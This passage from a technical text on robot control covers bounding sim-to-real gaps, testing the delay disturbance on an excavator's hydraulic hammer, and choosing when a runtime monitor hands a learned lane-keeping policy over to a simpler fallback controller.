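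A limit can also vary with the machine's state, since a simulator may be accurate at low speed and poor at high speed. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) trains a network to bound the mismatch between a mathematical model and a more realistic simulator, and designs the controller to withstand that mismatch. Its experiments used a simulator as the "real" system. In the physics simulator PyBullet, a controller designed without accounting for the mismatch left its safe region, while one that accounted for it stayed inside. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to random systems.

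Tests on physical machines can reveal disturbances missing from the model. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) describes learned policies for a mini-excavator with a hydraulic hammer. Messages between the sensors, the policy and the machine take time to arrive, but the training simulator had no such delays. Before using the real machine, the researchers ran the policies in a second simulator with the same learned dynamics, so that delay was the main change. Testing disturbances separately in this way helps identify which one causes a loss of performance. Comparing the STL robustness of runs before and after each change would show how much each disturbance reduces the margin.

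### Monitors and fallback controllers

A fallback controller makes the guarantee depend less on the learned policy. A monitor tracks the machine and hands control to a simpler, better understood controller when the margin gets too small. The conformal throttle filter in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* is a related device.

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) supervises learned robot motion with a symbolic controller. The method divides the robot's possible states into a finite number of cells and lists every cell that each action could lead to, including the effects of disturbances. It then searches these transitions for actions that reach the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The guarantee holds for the real robot only if the list includes every transition the robot can make.

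The monitor must also intervene early enough. Take the black-box lane-keeping policy again, with u = −x as the fallback. If the monitor switches as soon as the robot is more than 0.1 from the centre, the combined system tolerates pushes of up to 0.95, compared with 0.05 for the policy alone. If it waits until the distance exceeds 0.5, half the original margin, pushes of 0.06 can still break the rule:

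0, 0.06, 0.09, 0.105, 0.27, 0.48, 1.02

At a robustness of 0.48, the policy still controls the robot, and its next action takes the robot out of the lane. The right threshold for switching to the fallback depends on how far the policy can lower the robustness in one step, which the current robustness value does not measure. If nobody can analyse the policy, a cautious designer would assume it will take the largest action the motors allow, and would switch while the fallback could still recover from that action.

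The fallback has its own disturbance model. In this example, it assumes that position readings arrive on time. If they arrive one step late, as they might on a machine like the excavator, u = −x can fail.
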